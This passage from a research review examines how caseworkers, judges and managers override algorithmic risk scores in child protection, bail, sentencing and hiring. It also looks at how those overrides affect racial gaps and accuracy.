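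| Experiment | Participants | Punished after unfair AI | Punished after unfair human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b, a year after ChatGPT's release | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3, unfairness in one context and punishment in another | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

In all four experiments, people punished less often after an AI treated them unfairly than after a human did, by 7 to 13 percentage points. The gap was nearly the same in Experiments 2a and 2b, so greater familiarity with AI seems to have made little difference. According to Zhang and colleagues, participants blamed the AI less than the human for treating them unfairly, and this reduced their desire to punish injustice afterwards.

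The gap in these rates between people wronged by an AI and people wronged by a human could partly reflect humans making their victims angrier than usual, in which case "indifference" would be a misleading name for it. Blaming a wrongdoer also differs from feeling responsible for stopping one. But the experiments did measure action, and in at least the last three, the punishment benefited people other than the participant.

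A much larger difference in the table has nothing to do with AI. Fewer than one in five people punished in the first experiment, but most did in the later ones. In those, Zhang and colleagues had added a player who had behaved fairly, and punishing the selfish player also rewarded the fair one. The researchers did not assign people at random to the two versions, and other details may have changed. Even so, a jump of more than 50 percentage points suggests that people are far more willing to make a sacrifice when they can see who will benefit. Reviewers can see this when they have a claimant's letter in front of them, but not when they have only a row of scores.

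In an article for a general audience, Cian, Longoni and Kyung, three members of the team, ask whether an employee who gets an unfair shift from an AI would be less likely to report a co-worker's misconduct. The experiments make this plausible, but reporting a colleague involves risks that a game with a stranger does not.

Management by algorithm may also weaken employees' concern for each other even when nobody has treated them unfairly. *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation* (Granulo and Caprioli, 2024) reports five studies with 3,153 participants. In the field experiment, described in TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), about 1,000 gig workers wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. An algorithm guided and evaluated one group, and a person did the same for the other. The researchers then invited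 everyone to advise other people on writing slogans. Workers managed by the algorithm gave about 20% less advice, and their advice was worse, although their slogans were about as good as the other group's.

Granulo and Caprioli attribute this to objectification, or seeing other people as things to use. In a separate study, participants' motivation to help others fell when the algorithm evaluated performance, but not when it planned schedules. Motivation also fell when a human manager used the algorithm for evaluation. A survey of transport and logistics workers found a weaker effect among those with regular social contact at work, though employees who already like helping may also seek out their colleagues.

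The slogan writers helped other people less, so this is evidence about behaviour. It is only indirect evidence about overrides, because nobody had suffered an injustice and giving advice took little effort. It applies best when an algorithm assesses the reviewer's own work. A caseworker with an automated performance score may take less interest in a colleague who asks for a second opinion on a file, and perhaps in the family the file is about.

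### Accepting the cost

Some people will give up money to make an AI fairer, even when the AI does not belong to them. Researchers have tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Participants who knew their answers would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, giving up earnings to teach it fairness. This could benefit people the AI later deals with, much as an officer who corrects the address register helps future claimants.

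A player in a game loses money once and leaves, but an employee may have to answer for an override months later to an employer whose interests often come first, as in the Joint Research Centre's interviews. An override can also affect a reviewer's reputation, making them look conscientious or like someone who ignores good advice. If some employees override to protect their reputation, as in Weitzner's model, more overrides after a manager starts watching would not prove that employees had become more willing to take risks for applicants.

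What an employee stands to lose by stepping in can also affect whether they judge the decision unfair in the first place. In *When AI is Fairer Than Humans*, 1,880 Americans across three experiments judged financial decisions made by AI or humans. Participants considered the decision-maker fairer and more moral when an unfair decision benefited them than when it benefited others. Similarly, a loan officer whose bonus depends on repayment gains when a strict credit score turns away risky applicants, and may sincerely come to see those refusals as fair.

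The same officer also has a reason not to look closely. Suppose the software can explain each score, and an explanation might show that an applicant scored badly because of where she lives. An officer who never opens it doesn't have to choose between the bonus and the applicant. If asked later, the officer could truthfully say that nothing seemed unfair. An employer that saw few overrides might conclude that its staff agreed with the scores, when they had good reasons not to check them.

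### Less outrage, but also less obedience

Four experiments on unethical orders suggest that people carry out an algorithm's unfair instructions less readily than a human's, even if unfair algorithms outrage them less. In the first, 491 online participants played an HR officer who had to recommend a salary cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a single parent who earned $38,500. They made an initial recommendation and then heard from their supervisor, who was either a senior HR specialist or an AI program. The supervisor called for a cut of $4,151, saying that single parents were likely to be absent more often. Participants then made a final recommendation, knowing that the supervisor, human or AI, controlled their performance reviews and promotions.

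The researchers measured obedience by how far participants moved towards the instruction:

adherence = (final cut − initial cut) / (instructed cut − initial cut)

On a scale where 0 means that a participant ignored the instruction and 1 means full compliance, the average was 0.31 under the human supervisor and 0.24 under the AI, a standardised difference of 0.24. People resisted the AI somewhat more, but on average they still moved about a quarter of the way towards an openly discriminatory instruction. A participant who first proposed a cut of $1,000 for Jamie would end at about $1,977 with the human and $1,756 with the AI. Jamie would therefore keep roughly $220 more under the AI, but would still lose over $750 more than the participant first proposed.

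Unlike Bigman's, the experiment measured a decision about a third party, although that person, Jamie, was fictional. Both teams called the AI program CompNet and the human HR specialist Davie, so different names can't be the reason their results seem to conflict.

A better explanation is that the two teams measured reactions to different things, and that the same belief about machines can produce both results. People tend to think that software has less of a mind than a person, so that it is less able to reason, plan and feel. Someone who believes this will hesitate to call the software sexist, which reduces outrage, and may also see no moral authority in its instructions, which reduces obedience. In the salary experiment, participants attributed much less of a mind to the AI, and those who attributed less of a mind to their supervisor followed the instruction less. This analysis was exploratory,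 and the researchers treated the result as a hypothesis for their later experiments.

The participants were also in different positions. Bigman's participants read about discrimination that had already happened and only had to decide how they felt. The HR officers would have caused the harm themselves, and the supervisor had stated the discriminatory reason. Someone can feel little anger at a program and still refuse to sign what it proposes. Many real systems give a score without a reason, which would make refusal less likely because the employee may not realise there is anything to refuse.

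The researchers also used a statistical method called a causal forest to estimate who would react most differently to the AI and human supervisors. It repeatedly divides participants into groups with similar characteristics and compares the effect of the AI supervisor in each. The most informative characteristic was a general tendency to obey superiors without objecting. People with a strong tendency to do so obeyed the AI much less than the human, as did older and more experienced workers. These are estimates from one sample, but they suggest that deference to human bosses does not necessarily carry over to software.

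In most organisations, however, the AI only makes a recommendation, which a human manager expects employees to follow. An employee in that position may feel little outrage, because the score seems free of prejudice, and still obey the manager. None of these experiments tested this arrangement, which the benefits officer works under every day.

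## Have caseworkers made algorithmic decisions fairer in child protection?

Unlike participants in the experiments on hiring and discipline, staff who screen reports of child abuse can read a family's file, ask a colleague, or send someone to check on the children. Researchers have studied how these staff use risk scores in real cases, mostly in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which introduced a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016.

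### How the Allegheny tool works

Suppose a neighbour phones the county's hotline because the children next door seem hungry and often alone. A screener takes the call, looks up the family in the county's records, judges how much danger the children are in, and recommends either investigating or closing the report. The screener runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20, only after making this recommendation. A supervisor then reads the report and the score and makes the final decision. The law requires an investigation for some reports, such as those of bodily injury or sexual abuse, so the score can affect the decision only for other reports.

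*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that the county used until November 2018. It combined two models. One estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years of an investigation. The other estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county closed the report. Both models scored each child, and staff saw only the highest score in the family, whichever child or model it came from. The models used demographic data, criminal records, earlier contact with child welfare, publicly funded mental health care and use of public benefits. Staff complained that the score did not properly account for what the caller had just reported.

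Scores of 15 and above counted as high risk. If a child scored at least 18 for foster care, the screen labeled an investigation "mandatory", but a supervisor could close the report after documenting a reason. Supervisors did this for 21% of the children with that label. Staff could override the score in either direction. An investigation is the adverse decision, at least for the parents.

### A fault that produced wrong scores

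For roughly the first year and a half, a fault in the database queries returned zeros for some of the models' inputs, so a parent with a relevant record could appear to have none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used it in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to study 11,802 calls on which staff had a real choice.

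The fault showed staff wrong scores about endangered children, which researchers could not ethically have done as an experiment. The score on the screen could differ from what the family's record warranted, but staff could still read that record in full. The researchers recalculated what each score should have been and compared families who had the same score on the screen. If staff had only followed that score, they would have investigated these families equally often, whatever the correct score was.

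Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of them led to services for the family, compared with 15% for the other calls in that range. Staff investigated families who should have had the "mandatory" label about equally often whatever score appeared, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

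Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled "mandatory" and 57% of those labelled that way by mistake. Below the top of the scale, they treated families with inflated scores much like other families with the same displayed score. The fault is therefore good evidence that staff protected children whose scores were too low, but weaker evidence that they protected parents from false alarms. The second kind of protection is the closer parallel to the flagged housing claim.

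It is also unclear whether staff recognised wrong scores or had made up their minds before seeing them. The scores did have some influence. Staff investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the county introduced the tool, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among calls that the model would correctly label "mandatory". The fault mainly affected families whose records contained information that the database could miss, so staff who gave more weight to those records than the model did would have produced a similar pattern.

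De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still see the original records and had learned the job without a score. Newer staff may have less experience of working without a score to rely on. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of hotline screening, reports that less-experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of senior workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced.

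### The racial gap with and without the staff

Cheng and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, which the county has never allowed. In the simulation, the county investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and closed every other report. They used corrected scores, so the database fault did not affect the simulation. They then compared the simulated decisions with those staff made between August 2016 and May 2018.

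The article reported a gap between Black and white children of 20 percentage points under the score alone and 9 points after the staff's decisions. In April 2022, shortly before the researchers presented this work, the county sent them a better dataset and advised them to exclude different cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the calculations in *Extended Analysis*, and all the figures changed.

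| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Staff with the score, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Staff before the tool, original data | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Score alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the score, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
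| Staff before the tool, corrected data | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The main finding held after the correction: staff made less unequal decisions than the score alone would have. But the gap was 7.8 points before the tool existed and 7.1 afterwards, so staff reduced the disparity only in comparison with a policy of following the score alone, which nobody had adopted. A more cautious reading is that the tool could have more than doubled the gap, and that keeping people in charge prevented this.

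The corrected data also weaken the reason for choosing 15 as the cutoff. Cheng and colleagues chose it partly because the simulated policy then investigated about as many children as the staff did. In the corrected data, the policy would have investigated about 59% of Black and white children combined, while staff investigated about 47%. Investigating fewer children can by itself shrink the gap between the two groups. But this doesn't fully explain the staff's smaller gap, because the ratio between the groups was also lower. Under the score alone, Black children were 1.36 times as likely as white children to be investigated, compared with 1.16 times under the staff. In the original data, staff also had a smaller gap than the score at every cutoff the researchers tried.

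Staff narrowed the gap in two ways, with different effects on families. In the original data, 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children would have been investigated based on the score alone, but staff closed their reports. Another 13.1% of Black children and about 19.5% of white children would not have been investigated based on the score alone, but staff opened investigations. (The article prints 29.5% for the last figure, but its own totals imply 19.5%.) The first difference accounts for 4.7 percentage points of the narrowing and the second for 6.4. More than half of the improvement came from investigating white families who would not have been investigated based on the score alone. Some of their children may have needed help, but the gap would have narrowed even if none did.

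Cheng and colleagues first found that this greater equality came with lower accuracy, with 46.5% of the staff's decisions correct compared with 51.0% for the score alone. In the corrected data, the figures were 50.4% for the staff and 48.4% for the score, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. Their measure counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, and a closed report as correct if neither happened. This measure is doubtful because opening an investigation can itself make foster care more likely, so the decision affects the outcome used to judge it.

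### What the staff said they were doing

In July 2021, members of the same team watched nine screeners and four supervisors at work for about three hours each and then interviewed them. By then the county was using a second version of the tool, which had dropped public benefits as a predictor and added birth records.

The staff mostly talked about the children in the report. One screener reviewed a report on a family with a score of 20, many earlier reports and heavy use of public mental health care. The screener wanted to close it because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. Another reviewed a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The tool's recommendation was to close it, but the screener planned to have it investigated because the allegation was serious and somebody had made the same one before.

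Six screeners and three supervisors believed the tool scored families with long public records too high. One explained that a family on welfare would score higher than a comparable family with private insurance, because "those people go to private therapists" and the county never hears about it. The county disputes part of this, saying that for 45% of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had. Staff also discounted old information. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, quotes a worker as saying that somebody's prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

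Seven of the thirteen said that they did not base decisions on race, and one supervisor claimed to "have no idea what races people are". Five screeners considered race to allow for bias in the reports. One said that the county received many reports about African Americans and that a lot of them were "bogus". These five come closest to altruistic oversight for the sake of equal treatment. The others said they were acting for a particular child or family. The researchers had shown participants charts of the racial gap before asking how they kept their decisions fair, which may have encouraged some of them to talk about bias.

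A supervisor who had seen the figures said that the narrower gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". This is quite possible. Suppose 100 Black families and 100 white families have high scores, and old records are the main reason for 40 of the Black families' scores and 20 of the white families'. A supervisor who never looks at race decides that half of these records no longer matter and closes those reports. This spares 20 Black families and 10 white families, so the gap shrinks.

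The pattern of overrides in Allegheny fits this explanation. Staff closed thousands of reports on white families that the score had marked for investigation, and opened thousands of cases on Black families that it had not. Someone who wanted to equalise the totals would have had no reason to do either.

### What staff in Colorado said while they were deciding

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of the discussions themselves, rather than interviews in which people explain their decisions afterwards. The transcripts cover 207 reports discussed in 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a different statistical tool that also gives scores from 1 to 20. The meetings took place soon after the tool was introduced, several years before the article appeared. A randomised trial determined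 which teams could see the score. Those teams were supposed to discuss a report first, then look at the score, and then decide.

Caseworkers found scores in the middle of the range of little use. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen also showed the predicted chance of foster care at each score, which could have helped, but nobody discussed it. Very high or low scores attracted more attention. When such a score matched the team's view, people were pleased and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question a matching score.

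When a score differed from the team's judgment, the team looked for something wrong with the score. Caseworkers said the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or to alcohol, or left out context. They closed one report despite a score of 19 because the concerns were "from the past" and the county had already investigated them. In four other cases, they pointed out that the family was already in contact with social workers or that the parents had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor.

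Staff in Allegheny gave much the same reasons, but the Colorado evidence also shows the order of events. The team had usually made up its mind before it saw the score, and it criticized the tool afterwards. The missing context may well have been a good reason for the team's original view, but it is less clear that anyone had weighed it against the score. Some of the criticism was also guesswork, since caseworkers had three hours of training and several did not know which records the tool used. Finding fault only with unwelcome scores is close to selective adherence, even though the reasons sounded caring.

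Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, a score of 20 in a case of alleged sexual abuse led a team to alert colleagues already assessing the family. Both changes were towards more intervention. Across all the reports, scores were not significantly associated with decisions. This is odd even if the teams ignored the scores, because two sound assessments of the same danger should tend to agree. The sample was small enough to hide a modest link, but the scores may also have measured something different from what the teams were judging.

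The researchers saw no principled resistance to the tool. Nobody argued that the county should not score families, or treated the tool as a threat to their profession. The caseworkers knew they were being recorded and may have held back, though the researchers doubt it because the caseworkers chatted freely about their private lives. The caseworkers treated the score as another document in the file and thought they were doing their job. On this evidence, staff can regularly depart from a score without thinking of themselves as protecting anyone from it.

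This makes algorithmic nonconformism a poor explanation for the results in either county. The results are also less dependable than they would be if staff had set out to correct a bias. The narrower gap in Allegheny arose because staff distrusted information that happened to weigh more heavily on Black families. If the county changed the model's data, or staff came to distrust a different kind of information, the same habits could leave the gap unchanged or widen it.

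### When the score makes staff fairer

Paying attention to an algorithm's score can also make caseworkers' decisions fairer. *Better Together?* reports a field experiment in which giving workers access to a risk score reduced the racial gap in investigations of children with low scores, possibly by changing the stereotypes they used to judge families.

*Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2023) summarizes research that the county commissioned. It reports that racial differences shrank after the county introduced the tool and changed related policies. The corrected figures in *Extended Analysis*, however, show almost no change in the racial gap in investigations. The two teams used different methods, and the policy changes could account for some of the county's result, so it is hard to say how much the score itself helped.

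Newer studies make it unlikely that such scores generally worsen disparities when people make the final decision. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised evaluation with 4,752 children's referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, examined 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting these tools lowered confirmed cases of maltreatment by around 1% among investigated children. The decrease was concentrated among lower-risk, Black and Hispanic children.

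These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared staff using a score with the score alone. The other researchers compared staff who had a score with staff who did not. A score may help staff make better decisions than they would without it, and those decisions may still be better than following the score alone.

### What an investigation can and cannot tell us

All the figures on racial gaps in Allegheny count investigations, which don't prove maltreatment. After the county introduced the tool, 56% of the investigations that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied ended without services for the family. A closed report doesn't prove that a child was safe either. If Black children in the county face greater hardship, some gap in investigations may reflect real need, and closing it completely would leave some of them without help. But if callers report Black families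 too readily, as several screeners believed, even a gap of 7 points is too wide. Researchers can't settle this with these data, because the later reports and foster-care placements they use as a check come from the same callers and agency. The staff made outcomes less unequal than the score alone would have, but whether they made them fairer depends on facts about the families that nobody has measured.

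Much of the evidence about overrides also comes from Allegheny County, where both quantitative studies cover largely the same period and the first version of the tool. On its current webpage, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's Department of Human Services describes the tool as still in use and intended to support professional judgment, not replace it.

The defaults have changed since those studies, however. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the same department explains that the software now defaults to an investigation for the highest scores and to closing the report if the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override either default and, according to the county, "do so regularly". During the database fault, staff did best at finding endangered children with low scores, and they could investigate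 those children without overriding a default. If a supervisor notices such a child today, the default may be to close the report, and the supervisor would first have to override it, as the screener in the medicine case wanted to do.

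## When do overrides make outcomes less fair?

In Allegheny County, child protection staff's decisions produced a smaller racial gap than the risk score alone would have. Judges overriding similar scores have often done worse. In Kentucky, their overrides widened the bail gap between Black and white defendants with the same score. In a large mid-Atlantic city, 90% of judges chose whom to release less accurately than the algorithm they overrode. Judges in Virginia used their discretion partly to keep young people out of prison, which is harder to call unfair. All four places used statistical risk scores, and the decisions date from 2023 or earlier.

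### How a risk score reaches a judge

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the conditions for releasing the defendant before trial. Judges often set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to get out. By law, they should set the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. A pretrial risk score predicts misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

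Kentucky has used such scores since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes the version used from March 2011 to June 2013. A court officer interviewed the defendant and filled in a checklist of yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history, which gave a score from 0 to 24. Within 24 hours of the booking, the officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could also mention the risk level, which was low for up to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13, and high for 14 or more. The judge never heard the score itself and decided within a few minutes.

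In June 2011, a new state law made the risk level a required part of the call and added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give the officer a reason, such as "flight risk".

The legislature wanted judges to be far more lenient than they had been. The recommendation against money bail covered 90% of cases, but judges had previously gone without it in only 32%. Matching the old rate would have required a cutoff of about 4 points instead of 14. A judge who overrode the recommendation may therefore have accepted the prediction but disagreed with the legislature about how much risk to tolerate.

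Judges also have their own reputations to consider. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

chance of detention × blame for detaining < chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

Suppose that money bail has a 50% chance of keeping a defendant in jail, and that release without it carries a 20% chance of misconduct. The judge weighs the blame for a new offence at 10, but the blame for a needless detention at only 2, because a person in jail can't show that release would have been safe. The expected blame is 0.5 × 2 = 1 for money bail and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for release, so the judge sets bail. If a recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, the 10 might fall to 4. The expected blame for release would then be 0.8, which is less than the 1 for bail, and the judge would release the same defendant.

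The model fits what happened to defendants charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these people were low-risk. Yet the share they released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points after the law, from 66% before it.

Leniency can also do harm, because a released defendant may hurt somebody and other defendants can lose out. If a judge releases about 70 of every 100 defendants, each risky defendant released means a safer one stays in jail.

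### Same score, different bail in Kentucky

An earlier version of the Kentucky paper, Albright (2024), compared the new law's effects on Black and white defendants. High-risk cases served as the control group because their recommendation had not changed. If leniency rose among low- and moderate-risk defendants but not among high-risk ones, the law was the likely cause.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
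|---|---|---|
| Cases | 119,427 | 22,662 |
| Released without money bail before the law | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Estimated effect of the recommendation | +17.5 points | +9.4 points |

The two groups started almost level, but white defendants then gained nearly twice as much. The gap also appeared between Black and white defendants with the same number of points. If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual difference was 9.3 percentage points, so most of the gap came from the judges' overrides. In Kentucky, these were adverse decisions in which the judge demanded money after the state had recommended release without payment.

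The racial difference probably came mostly from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges treating Black defendants more harshly. When Albright let the effect of the law vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for all defendants. A judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded about 4 points less to the law.

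A made-up example shows how this produces a gap. One judge hears 95 white and 5 Black defendants and releases half of each group without money bail. A second judge hears 60 white and 40 Black defendants and releases 30% of each group without money bail. Neither judge distinguishes by race, but overall 42% of white defendants avoid money bail, compared with 32% of Black defendants.

It is unclear why the second kind of judge would be stricter. Albright suggests that a recommendation gives an elected judge less political cover in a racially mixed county. But the link between who a judge's defendants are and how the judge responds is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether the county is rural, so the cause might be some other difference between urban and rural counties. The 2025 version leaves the racial comparison out of its main text and focuses on the overall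 effect. It estimates that the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cutoff.

According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. It rose by 4, from 63% to 67%. This is a smaller rise than Albright found in decisions without money bail, presumably because many defendants had already been paying to get out, and the law mainly saved them money.

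### Whom judges spared in Virginia

Virginia's judges received their scores later in the process, when sentencing people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a checklist that the state introduced in July 2002 for drug, larceny and fraud cases. The state wanted to send the lowest-risk quarter of these offenders to probation or another alternative to prison or jail. A box on the cover sheet showed the judge who qualified. Prosecutors influenced many of the sentences through plea deals, so the decisions described here as the judges' were not always theirs alone.

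In the first of two comparisons, the researchers looked at people just on either side of the cutoff, who were alike except for the ticked box. Those who narrowly missed the recommendation were 6 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% longer. So the recommendation influenced judges, although they followed it only 44% of the time.

For the second comparison, Stevenson and Doleac measured how sentences changed after 2002 for people who were eligible for the tool and people who were not. Overall incarceration of eligible offenders stayed the same. Since low-risk people received shorter sentences, others must have received longer ones, even though the state had introduced the tool only to spare people incarceration. Judges apparently treated the missing tick as a reason to sentence more harshly. New convictions did not fall either, and by one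 estimate they rose by about a percentage point.

Age explains part of this result. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, more than the 9 points for having been locked up five or more times as an adult. The checklist therefore recommended diversion for few young people, but judges often diverted them anyway, in keeping with an old tradition of treating youth as a reason for mercy. People under 23 still fared worse after the tool arrived. Relative to older defendants, their chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences by 12%. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 percentage points and 53%.

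The results on race are less reassuring. Across the state, Stevenson and Doleac found no change in the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences, though they could not rule out a moderate increase for Black defendants. The gap grew in the courts that responded most to the tool. Part of the increase came from Black defendants' higher average scores. The rest arose because judges were more often lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. If judges had always followed the tool, the gap might also have widened slightly, but that result depended on how the researchers ran the simulation.

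The journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), keeps the main conclusion about age and puts more weight on a benefit of following the tool's recommendations. If judges had followed them strictly, fewer people would have gone to prison or jail, but young people would have served longer sentences. The judges' overrides protected young defendants but harmed low-risk older ones, whom the tool would have diverted from prison or jail.

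### Nine judges in ten

Neither study establishes how well individual judges choose. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried to measure this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that had adopted a pretrial score earlier than most. Judges there often overrode the score to detain low-risk defendants and to release high-risk ones.

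A lenient judge will see more missed court dates than a strict one simply because the lenient judge releases more people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 112 of them miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would have released the 700 with the lowest scores. If 95 of those would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's choices led to 17 more cases of misconduct with the same number of people released. These numbers are invented, but they match the study's average result of 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%.

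The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so defendants with similar scores were alike from one judge to the next. The researchers could therefore estimate the missing outcomes from the cases of more lenient judges. If misconduct among low-scoring defendants is 12% for judges who release 80% of them and 13% for judges who release 90%, extending a straight line gives 14% for a judge who releases them all. The result depends on how well such a line fits, but several other ways of drawing it gave similar answers, as did a more cautious method that only set upper and lower limits.

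By this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of judges would have had less misconduct if they had picked their overrides by tossing a coin. The 90% and 10% figures are unchanged in the journal version (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025).

The better judges resembled their colleagues in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, and were spread evenly between lenient and strict. They overrode the algorithm about as often as other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not identify them by their override rates. The one notable difference in background was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

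The better and weaker judges differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to predict each judge's decisions from the recorded data alone. The better judges outperformed this imitation of them, so the other information they considered must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, which means the extra information was making their decisions less accurate.

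The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, which is only weakly related to risk. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges were much more likely to require counselling or addiction treatment. In a survey about setting money bail, the better judges put far more importance on mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford, while the weaker judges put far more on demographic factors, including race.

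The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to news about other people. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants who had nothing to do with it. Misconduct did not measurably change.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives less reason to prefer the algorithm. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues report that a court gave its judge a pretrial score in some cases, chosen at random, and withheld it in others. The score's recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and the score alone generally did worse than the judge. The trial covered one county and a different tool, so it doesn't refute the finding that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode badly, but it does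 mean that courts elsewhere can't assume their own score would beat their judges.

### Managers and civil servants

Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found a similar problem in companies that tested job applicants and let managers overrule the test's recommendations. According to Angelova and colleagues, managers who often overrode the test ended up with worse hires overall. If those managers had been good at spotting people the test had missed, making more exceptions should have improved their hires. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, reads the study as showing that managers often acted on personal biases instead of useful private information. Such a bias could be prejudice against a group, but it could also be a preference for people who share the manager's hobbies, which would still put other applicants at a disadvantage.

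Employees may sometimes override an AI to look independent rather than to protect the applicant. Almog paid 220 people to sort blurred images, with a second opinion from an AI that was right 85% of the time. Half of them knew that a researcher would discuss their use of the AI with them in a short video call afterwards. They switched to the AI's answer about 10% less often than the others, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points, even though they earned nothing for looking independent. In hiring, the same behavior could harm applicants.

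Selective adherence is harder to detect than a general reluctance to follow advice. A reviewer can accept a normal share of recommendations and still do harm by accepting the unfavourable ones mainly for people from a stereotyped group. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in experiments in the Netherlands. Members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, with no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a human expert. The pattern did not appear in a later experiment with civil servants.

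That second experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relying on an algorithm wrongly pursued families for fraud, with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the civil servants' result may not last once memories fade. A simpler explanation could also be that trained officials are less prone to the problem than the public. The experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

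### Aims that the score leaves out

These studies judge overrides by missed court dates, new arrests and how well new employees work out, but a judge or manager may have other goals. Stevenson and Doleac describe the overrides in Virginia as "suggestive of alternative objectives".

The reply succeeds for young defendants in Virginia. Sentencing is supposed to reflect how much blame a person deserves as well as how likely they are to offend again. A judge who gives a 19-year-old probation despite a high risk score may agree that the risk is high, so it would be wrong to count the decision as a prediction error. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier research may have overstated judges' mistakes for this reason. Leniency may harm future victims, but a court can state its reason publicly and apply it to every 19-year-old.

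This defence applies less well to bail, because the law requires judges to consider only what bears on the risk of misconduct. It expressly rules out other aims, such as punishing a defendant for not admitting guilt. Some people might still think a judge was right to release a mother whose children would otherwise go into care. If many overrides were made for reasons like this, the judges in the mid-Atlantic city would look worse than they were.

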